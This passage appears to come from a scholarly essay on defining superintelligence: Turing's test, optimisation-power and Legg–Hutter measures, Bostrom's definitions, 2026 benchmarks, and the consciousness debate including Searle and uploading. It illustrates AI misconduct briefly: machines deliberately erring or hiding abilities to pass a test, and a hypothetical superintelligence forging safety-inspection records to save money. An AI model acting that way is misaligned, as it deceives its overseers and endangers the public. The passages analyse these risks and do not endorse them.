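Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and Chalmers stipulated that intelligence in his argument means behaviour. Both followed an older approach. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a behavioural test, and later writers turned the idea of judging a machine by its performance into a formula. By 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, "intelligent" mostly meant "capable" in this debate.

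### Turing's substitute question

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens by asking whether machines can think, but within a paragraph drops that question in favor of one about a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from ordinary usage, Turing thought, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

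In the first version of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The interrogator can't see or hear them, so they compete only on what they can say. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man, which is closer to the test people know today.

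Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. His forecast came true about 25 years late, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that interrogators in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona.

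Even Turing did not treat passing his test as a requirement for intelligence. He called very strong the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He answered only that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Passing the test is therefore at most a sufficient condition for thinking. The test also rewards human weaknesses. In one of Turing's specimen answers, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets a total 100 too low. He later suggested that a machine would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

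Turing's imitation game is a poor basis for defining superintelligence because, as Kurzweil observed, a far superior machine would have to hide its abilities to pass. But Turing showed that people could argue about machine intelligence without first agreeing on what thinking is. In reply to one critic, he added that they didn't need to solve the mysteries of consciousness first either.

### Optimisation power

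Yudkowsky wanted a measure of intelligence that did not use humans as its standard. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he discussed 71 definitions collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside. He found the 18 from AI researchers more useful, and these tended to describe intelligence as success at reaching goals.

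His own proposal appears in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It starts with a list of possible outcomes, ranked by how much the agent prefers them. One then counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the result)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent that gets its second choice out of eight has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation power. A one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits. By this measure, an agent is powerful if it regularly gets results that would almost never happen by chance. Applying the measure requires some knowledge of what the agent wants, because any sequence of thirty coin tosses is a one-in-a-billion event and would look like a great success if someone had wanted exactly that sequence.

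The number of bits also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If someone adds 1,016 outcomes that nobody wants to the original eight, the second choice becomes worth 9 bits, although the agent has done no better. *How to measure optimisation power* similarly questions what counts as a million random tries. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate exact figures for most real problems, and thought of the measure as an ideal to approximate.

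He also did not regard optimisation power alone as intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes a system that can do only one thing. For efficiency, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources the system uses, or by the amount of optimisation that somebody else had to put into building it. (Bostrom's formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion uses "optimisation power" differently, for the design effort that goes into improving a system.)

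### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) was published ten months before Yudkowsky's posts and presented a measure of intelligence that covers many domains. Legg and Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, looked for what definitions of human intelligence had in common and arrived at a one-sentence definition, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to reach its goals "in a wide range of environments".

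They then compare this definition with others, some of which require more. The psychologist J. Drever wrote in 1952 that intelligence is present where an animal or person is aware, however dimly, of how its behaviour relates to an objective. Legg and Hutter see many similarities to their own definition, since both involve choosing actions to reach an objective, but theirs does not require awareness. They object to definitions that rely on consciousness or creativity because these only shift the problem to defining another difficult word.

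Their mathematical version treats life as a series of turns. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. Always guessing one is the best strategy if the coins are fair. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. The agent's overall score is:

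Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each possible action after any given history.
- μ (mu) is one environment, described by the probability that it returns each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
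- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add everything up, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

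The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests use the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets the maximum reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

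| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores slightly higher than the specialist in A. A specialist in C would score only 0.125. Deep Blue is closer to this second specialist, because the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude learning program, which only records which actions have led to rewards, has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov.

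Legg and Hutter's formula contains actions, observations, rewards and probabilities, but no term for experience, so two agents that behave identically get the same score whatever happens inside them. Legg and Hutter accept this even for an impossibly large look-up table with a stored answer for every situation, because they care whether it can solve a huge range of problems, not how it does so.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top of the scale. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by testing an agent on a large random sample of simulated environments. They admit that they don't know how well a person would do. Much of the human brain specialises in processing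 input from the human senses, so people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

The weights cause a more serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. If another reference computer needs one more bit to describe B, B's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8, the generalist's total falls to 0.45, and the specialist wins with 0.5. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change the ranking, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. Hutter and Jan Leike later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective.

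*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the formula a conscientious effort but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is questionable, because even if preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to learn about the world, it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds should count for more. The formula shows at most that one can define intelligence in general terms without mentioning people or minds, but it does not provide a neutral ranking.

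Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence has had more influence than their formula. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses it as the starting point for a working definition of AGI and calls it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. This merges two different measures of success at reaching goals: Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, of how improbable a result is, and Legg and Hutter's total score for how well an agent does across environments.

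### Bostrom's changing definition

Bostrom defined superintelligence at least three times: in the paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), and his 2014 book of the same name. His wording also moved towards performance.

| | 1998 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "an intellect" | "a general intelligence" | "any intellect" |
| How it compares | "much smarter than" | "vastly outperforms" | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of" |
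| Compared with whom | "the best human brains" | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| In what | "practically every field" | "every significant cognitive domain" | "virtually all domains of interest" |

"Smarter" describes a quality of mind, while "outperforms" and "cognitive performance" describe results. The practical difference is small, because Bostrom's 1998 definition already compared intellects field by field. It also lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. The later two definitions don't, so readers have to decide which domains are "significant" or "of interest", and to whom.

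The change from "the best human brains" to "humans" seems to lower the standard. Read literally, the 2014 wording could cover a machine far better than the average person but no better than the leading experts. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, since elsewhere in the book he describes superintelligences as greatly outperforming the best current human minds. He does not quantify "greatly" in any version of the definition.

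The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of. In Bostrom's 1998 paper, it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. He pointed out, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

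### Three forms of superintelligence

The 2014 book distinguishes three ways an intellect could be superior. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly the way humans think better than other animals.

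According to *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group summary of that chapter, each form is especially good at different tasks. A collective does best when people can split the work into parts and do them at the same time. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. But Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the others and so accomplish the same things.

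A corporation is a collective intelligence but not yet a superintelligent one. It can design an aircraft, which no employee could do alone, but it is slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person, and the company itself contributes only the security procedures it worked out months or years earlier. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies partly because he did not consider them intellects. In his 2014 account, a much larger or better organised group of minds could qualify in principle. He suggests that humanity today might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when there were far fewer people.

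An ordinary mind running a thousand times faster could do a 2,000-hour year of work in two hours. Bostrom's 2014 account counts it as a speed superintelligence, but it fits the 1998 phrase "much smarter" less well, because each of its thoughts is no better than before. The extra speed doesn't raise its score in Legg and Hutter's formula, because the agent and environment take turns and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Accounts of the intelligence explosion disagree about speed in the same way. Defining intelligence by performance doesn't resolve the disagreement, because one still has to decide whether to limit the time allowed.

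A system that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at everything else meets none of Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence. In 2014 he said the same of a chess program, though he added that superiority in a single domain could still be important. Mathematics has many more uses than chess, so such a system could transform parts of science without being superintelligent. Legg and Hutter's score is a total, so a very high reward in some environments can make up for failure in others, as it nearly did for the specialist in the table. Their formula therefore excludes such a system less clearly than Bostrom's definitions, which don't allow that kind of compensation.

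### Many abilities, one number

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that minds can't be ranked because intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which a person could not, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than a person. Kelly expected AI to produce many different kinds of minds, each good at some things and bad at others.

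Psychologists can defend a single intelligence score for humans because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern they call the general factor, or g. Machines need not follow this pattern, which is a strong objection to giving them a single score. Legg and Hutter themselves warn that a computer might get a respectable IQ by combining programs written for specific types of question, yet be useless at anything else.

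But one mind can exceed another without a common scale. If a machine were better than every person at science, strategy, persuasion and nearly everything else, it would be superior however anyone weighted those abilities. Bostrom's definition takes this form, so Kelly's objection doesn't make it meaningless. The objection is a bigger problem for the intelligence explosion argument, which depends on some quantity that keeps rising. Chalmers tried to supply one with his capacity G.

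Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill at a task does not show intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it into the system in advance. A fluency test, for example, would not distinguish someone who learned a language in a month from someone who took ten years to reach the same level. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

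Legg and Hutter had considered a similar argument about computing resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two just for having a smaller brain. This is a good answer to anyone who would divide intelligence by brain size or electricity use, but Chollet is concerned with experience and built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter's formula takes partial account of experience, since a slow learner collects less reward while it learns, but it makes no deduction for knowledge a designer built in. Yudkowsky's proposal to divide by prior optimisation is closer to Chollet's view.

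Which definition is better depends on what someone wants to know. Someone worried about what a machine can do this year needs to measure its skills, because a system that can break into a computer network is just as dangerous if it needed a million examples to learn how. Predicting how a machine will handle a problem it wasn't trained on requires Chollet's measure.

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, objects to the word "intelligence" itself. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he argues that people have long used claims about intelligence to justify hierarchies, including patriarchy, colonial rule and scientific racism. He thinks this history still influences debates about AI. People who have learned to associate intelligence with the right to rule will readily imagine that a more intelligent machine would dominate them.

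Legg and Hutter knew that intelligence testing had a controversial history, and they based their measure on computation partly to avoid favouring any culture or species. Defining intelligence as capability also implies nothing about who deserves power. Cave's history may explain why people so readily fear superintelligence, but it can't show that the fears are wrong, since a machine able to take control of something could do so whether or not anyone thought it had a right to. His criticism applies better to writers who move from "performs better" to "is superior" without noticing the difference. It is also a reason to say "capability" when that is all one means.

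### Measuring capability in 2026

Nobody uses Legg and Hutter's formula to test commercial AI systems. Researchers rely on more limited measures, three of which come up often in arguments about whether AI is approaching or has reached human level.

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

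A system with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person two days. It fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks tested have clear goals that a grader can check. Many jobs also depend on knowledge of particular colleagues and customers, which a newly hired expert would lack too.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the pattern of scores to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167. The index is useful for tracking progress, but Epoch sets the scale by reference to AI models, and no point on it marks human ability. Kelly's objection also applies, because two models with the same score can have different strengths.

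ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to what Chollet wanted to measure. It is a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. Humans can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

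The gap between those two results shows how much a capability score can depend on the equipment around a model. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation, which designed the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Even a score of 99.9 per cent would not be evidence of superintelligence, because people can also solve the games, and Bostrom's definition requires a system to be far better than people. METR's horizon can keep rising while a system remains worse than experts at tasks that are hard to grade. None of the three measures covers the general wisdom or social skills that Bostrom listed in 1998. Showing that a system is superintelligent would require comparing it directly with the best people in many fields, and researchers would first have to agree on which fields.

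## Why consciousness was left out of the definition

A machine could get a perfect score on every measure described so far without feeling anything. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as seeing colours or feeling pain, which a thermostat presumably lacks. "Sentience" often means the same thing, or more narrowly the ability to feel pleasure and pain.

Bostrom, Chalmers and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all left consciousness out of their accounts of machine intelligence because they thought people could work out what a superintelligent machine would do, and how dangerous it might be, without knowing whether it felt anything. None of them left it out on the grounds that machines can't be conscious.

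### Computers that "wake up"

Earlier writers on the singularity had freely mixed intelligence and consciousness. In 1993, Vinge wrote of computers that were "awake" and networks that might "wake up". He expected "self-aware machines", and imagined a startled researcher protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic. His quotation marks suggest that he used "awake" loosely, but he never made clear whether he meant that the machines would have experiences.

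This led Vinge into a mistake about Searle. He names Searle and Penrose as critics of machine "sapience", and thinks there might never be a singularity if either is right. This makes sense for Penrose, because if human minds can do things that no computer can, designing better hardware might be one of them. But Searle's objection is that behaving like a person is not enough for having a mind, which gives no reason to doubt a singularity. A program that designed excellent chips without understanding them would still keep the runaway progress Vinge describes going.

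Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources in reaching goals, which a machine could have without being conscious. But Kurzweil also regards being conscious as a spiritual experience, and predicts that machines of this century will go to church, meditate, pray and claim to be conscious. Readers could easily conclude that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be conscious.

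### Turing's answer to Jefferson

In 1950, Turing had already discussed what he called the argument from consciousness. He took it from Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Jefferson added that it would be an easy trick to make a machine signal grief when its valves fused.

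Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, summarises Turing's reply to Jefferson. By Jefferson's standard, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same applies to other people. Anyone who applies the standard consistently must doubt every mind except their own. Turing expected most people to give up the standard instead. He also imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. If the machine kept giving good answers, he thought, Jefferson would stop calling it an easy trick.

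This shows that Jefferson demanded too much proof, but not that good conversation is enough to establish consciousness. People rely on more than conversation when they judge one another. Humans share the same kind of brain and the same origin, so if one has experiences, the others very probably do too. That reasoning doesn't extend to a computer. People still disagree about whether today's chatbots feel anything, even though the chatbots can discuss the wording of a sonnet at length.

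### A sentence added in 1998

The definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's (1997) draft, dated 10 December, leaves open what the intellect is made of but does not mention consciousness. In *FAQ*, a message to a mailing list the following August, Bostrom (1998) added that the definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence "is conscious and has subjective experiences". By October he had put almost the same sentence into the paper.

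In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called his definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He wrote that whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for some moral questions, but that his book was mainly about the causes and consequences of superintelligence. In a note, he also set aside "true intentionality", which a mind has if its thoughts are really about something. He thought a machine could have it, but that the question seemed irrelevant to his book. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes both passages because Searle had reviewed the book without mentioning either.

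Chalmers, who measured intelligence by behaviour in his argument for the singularity, also explains why consciousness needs different treatment. From a complete description of a system's physical structure, people might be able to work out everything about its behaviour, and so whether it is intelligent in this sense, but it seems they couldn't work out whether it has experiences. He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows all about the physical processes of colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red, because she has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Researchers can test whether a machine designs a better machine, but they have no "consciousness meter" to detect experiences in a machine or even a mouse.

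Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that once people know how a system functions, no further question about experience remains. Even if they are right, finding out what a machine can do is much easier than finding out which functions amount to consciousness.

By the mid-2010s, this separation had become a standard reply to critics and journalists. Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, replied to several sceptics that his main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", as MIRI quotes him. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he complained that Hollywood plots about machines becoming conscious and hating humans miss the point. Anneborg quotes his conclusion that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

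The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, included AI turning conscious in a list of myths about advanced AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, wrote the page and called this a myth because he thinks consciousness is the wrong thing to fear. He points out that if a driverless car hits someone, it makes no difference to that person whether the car has experiences. He leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, which he considers an interesting question in its own right.

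### The reasoning, and a machine with no inner life

Bostrom, Chalmers and Russell don't set out their shared reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. A machine affects the rest of the world only through what it does.
2. What it does depends on its information, its goals and its abilities.
3. People can describe all of these without deciding whether the machine feels anything.
4. Therefore, people can predict the machine's effects without deciding that either.

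A "goal" here is just an outcome that the machine's choices tend to bring about.

Suppose a superintelligence with no inner life runs a country's power stations, and its goal is to produce electricity as cheaply as possible. It has data showing that safety inspections are expensive, and it can forge the records. Unless something else in its goals prevents it, it will forge them, and eventually a power station will fail, even though the system feels no greed or spite. Now suppose the machine has experiences and takes pleasure in every penny it saves. If its information, goals and abilities are unchanged, it will still forge the records and the power station will still fail.

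MIRI similarly argues that people can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether it is conscious, although the answer affects how they ought to treat it.

The comparison assumes that a machine could have the same abilities with or without consciousness, which may be false. Nobody knows what consciousness does for humans, and MIRI accepts that a machine might need something like it to plan, or to understand other minds, as well as people do. In a possible example from Anneborg, a human driver can consider the weather and her own condition and decide that it would be safer to walk. A self-driving car may drive better than she does, but if a passenger tells it to go home, it will try. Anneborg suspects that the car doesn't make the driver's kind of decision because it lacks conscious reflection.

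A car that can't refuse to drive in bad weather may be worse for it, although engineers could presumably program a car to refuse without making it conscious. The shortcoming affects what the car does, so a performance test would reveal it. If some ability requires consciousness, a machine without consciousness will lack that ability and, if the ability is important enough, won't meet Bostrom's definition. The definition can therefore stay neutral on whether intelligence requires consciousness. The question still matters for forecasts, because anyone who thinks that good planning requires consciousness, and that machines can't have it, should not expect superintelligence.

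The second premise also has a practical problem. It implies that knowing a machine's feelings doesn't further help people predict its behaviour once they know its goals, but they may not know its goals. A machine that can suffer might be more likely to care about suffering in others, or to resist people who hurt it. If so, evidence about its feelings would be evidence about its goals. The argument therefore shows that people don't need to know about consciousness if they know enough about everything else, which is a weaker claim than Russell's slogan.

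### Searle's objection

Searle thought consciousness was exactly what mattered. He reviewed Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014, alongside one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the central passages. Searle accepts that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying an aeroplane or winning at chess, where nobody needs to care whether the computer is conscious. But if we fear a malicious superintelligence, he argues, the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness. He says computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they won't rise up and kill people on their own.

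*Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if Searle is right, many effective altruists may be wasting their time, since the movement has put a lot of effort into AI risk.

Searle's denial that computers have minds rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. In his 1990 version for Scientific American, he knows no Chinese and sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to put together other symbols and hand them back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions, such as what his favourite colour is, and the symbols he returns are answers. The rule book is so good that nobody could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

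The person in the room still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his view, an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain would have a mind, but it would not get those powers from its program.

The usual response, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. After Searle used a chess version of the room against *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil argued along these lines that a single neuron doesn't understand anything, but a brain full of neurons does. Searle's answer to the systems reply was that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His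 critics object that a second mind that did understand Chinese might then exist in his head without his knowing. Philosophers still disagree about this.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether the Chinese room understands Chinese. If someone outside asks in Chinese which of two mushrooms is safe to eat, and the rules produce the wrong answer, a person who eats the wrong mushroom as a result will be poisoned whether or not anyone or anything in the room understood the question. The thought experiment works only because a system can behave as if it understands when it doesn't, and Bostrom relies on the same possibility.

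MIRI replies in the same way to Searle's own example, Deep Blue. Searle maintained that the computer did not literally play chess against Kasparov because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, and would hardly care whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

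Hibbard, a computer scientist, thinks that Searle has the relationship between behaviour and inner processes backwards. Searle had written that the inner processes are what matter, and that if they are wrong, the behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, which is why Google worked hard on the safety of its driverless cars. He is right about the danger but a little unfair to Searle, because the sentence he objects to is about how to build an artificial brain that does what real brains do.

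Searle and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Searle agrees that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight. He denies only that computers could intentionally set out to do so on their own. Bostrom's argument doesn't require the machine to intend anything in Searle's sense. They still disagree about whether a machine without real motives could take a harmful course that nobody had chosen for it. Software with no motives has already done this on a small scale. In 2012, according to MIRI, faulty code in the trading software of the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades that nobody at the firm wanted, losing $440 million in 45 minutes.

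Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares the most powerful computer with a table, which doesn't know or care what it is holding, and concludes that computers are no more likely than tables to rise up against people. But a computer can choose between actions according to where they lead, as Deep Blue does with its moves, and a table can't. That ability makes the behaviour of computers worth worrying about, even if they are as unconscious as tables.

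According to COVE's summary for students, *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, the review also makes the more radical argument that computation exists only relative to an observer. In Searle's view, when a machine turns 2 and 2 into 4, the marks it produces mean nothing until a person interprets them, whereas human consciousness exists whatever anyone else thinks about it. Even if he is right, this gives little protection from dangerous machines. A missile's computer may calculate a course only in the eyes of an observer, but where the missile lands doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

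Like Searle, the roboticist Rodney Brooks assumed that a dangerous AI would have to be a certain kind of mind, but he was less pessimistic about eventually building one. He thought people who worried about AI underestimated how hard it would be to create "sentient volitional intelligence". With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. AI systems can now do far more than they could then, but nobody can say whether they have a lizard's intentionality. Forecasting intentionality is therefore a poor way to predict what machines will be able to do.

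Searle's argument remains a useful warning against inferring a mind from a performance. Superintelligence would not prove that a machine is conscious, just as the replies from the room do not prove that the man inside speaks Chinese. Writers on AI risk often describe machines as wanting, knowing and believing things, but these words are shorthand unless someone shows otherwise. The argument also bears on responsibility. If the Knight Capital software had no motives, nobody can blame it for the loss, and the responsibility falls on the people who wrote and ran it.

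### Uploading

Consciousness became relevant again once the debate turned to whether a future with superintelligence would be good for the people in it. This is clearest with uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Chalmers thinks people will probably have to leave their biological brains behind in the long run to keep up with superintelligent machines. For anyone who hopes to merge with machines, as Kurzweil does, it matters a great deal whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person.

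Searle compared a computer simulation of a mind to a simulation of digestion, which can't digest a real pizza. Chalmers agrees that simulations leave some properties out, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a system's parts are organised. He argues that consciousness also depends only on how the parts are organised.

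To support his claim, Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. Her experience could vanish suddenly, fade away or stay as it was. Chalmers thinks a sudden end is extremely unlikely, because replacing one tiny part would then take her from a full mental life to none. If her experience faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. He finds this implausible as well, and concludes that her experience would stay as it was.

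The conclusion depends on how absurd it is for someone to be so badly wrong about her own experience. Asking her wouldn't show whether she was wrong, because the new parts guarantee that she would give the same answer either way. Chalmers also assumes that electronic parts could copy everything relevant a neuron does. The argument gives some support to the idea that machines can be conscious, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can reject it without contradiction.

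Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. The IEET's account of a 2014 debate between Chalmers and Pigliucci observes that people who consider uploading want to preserve their own stream of experience, not just consciousness in general. Chalmers gives two arguments that point in opposite directions:

- **Copying.** A machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and creates a digital version, DigiDave. The man who gets up from the scanner is obviously still Dave, so DigiDave seems to be a copy. Destroying Dave's brain during the scan would hardly turn the copy into Dave.
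- **Gradual replacement.** Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to end his life, so he apparently survives them all. If he can survive a replacement that takes eight years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours or seconds, and a scan that destroys the brain and replaces everything at once is only one step further.

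The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. He would be happy to be uploaded gradually. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, while 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die. The survey did not include a question about uploading.

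Searle raised a more practical difficulty in his review of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. If someone makes a million copies of himself, which one gets to vote, and which one owns his house? These questions would be harder if the copies were conscious, since each would have a claim to fair treatment.

### Suffering machines and an empty society

Vinge had already imagined minds equal to human ones that spend their whole existence on signal processing, and suggested that such a future might be more frightening than extinction. Chalmers faced a similar problem when he proposed, as a safety measure, keeping early AI systems in virtual worlds, where people could study them before giving them any access to the real one. He wrote that switching off a simulation because its systems were undesirable would be "a form of genocide" if they were conscious, and suggested running it more slowly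 instead.

Bostrom's 2014 book calls wrongs of this kind "mind crime". To understand human psychology, a superintelligence might simulate people, perhaps trillions of them, in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them once it had learned what it needed. The premises above count only a machine's effects on the rest of the world, so they leave out suffering inside the machine, which could be vast without anyone outside noticing.

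Bostrom also describes the reverse, a future with no suffering because there is nobody to suffer. If unconscious machines are cheaper workers than conscious ones, competition might favour them until no conscious beings are left. The result could be a society richer and more technologically advanced than any on Earth today, with nobody to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Someone who studied only its output could fully describe its economy without noticing that the society had no conscious members.

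In a separate literature, academics also wrote about how people ought to treat machines, though they often seemed unaware of one another's work. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces academic discussion of machine feelings back to at least 1949. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much sooner than anyone expected. Detailed work on machines' moral claims was rare until this century, when publications increased rapidly.

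Harris also describes a test that the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1960. Scriven suggested teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it has feelings or is a person. The first robot to answer yes would qualify as a person.

### LaMDA and after

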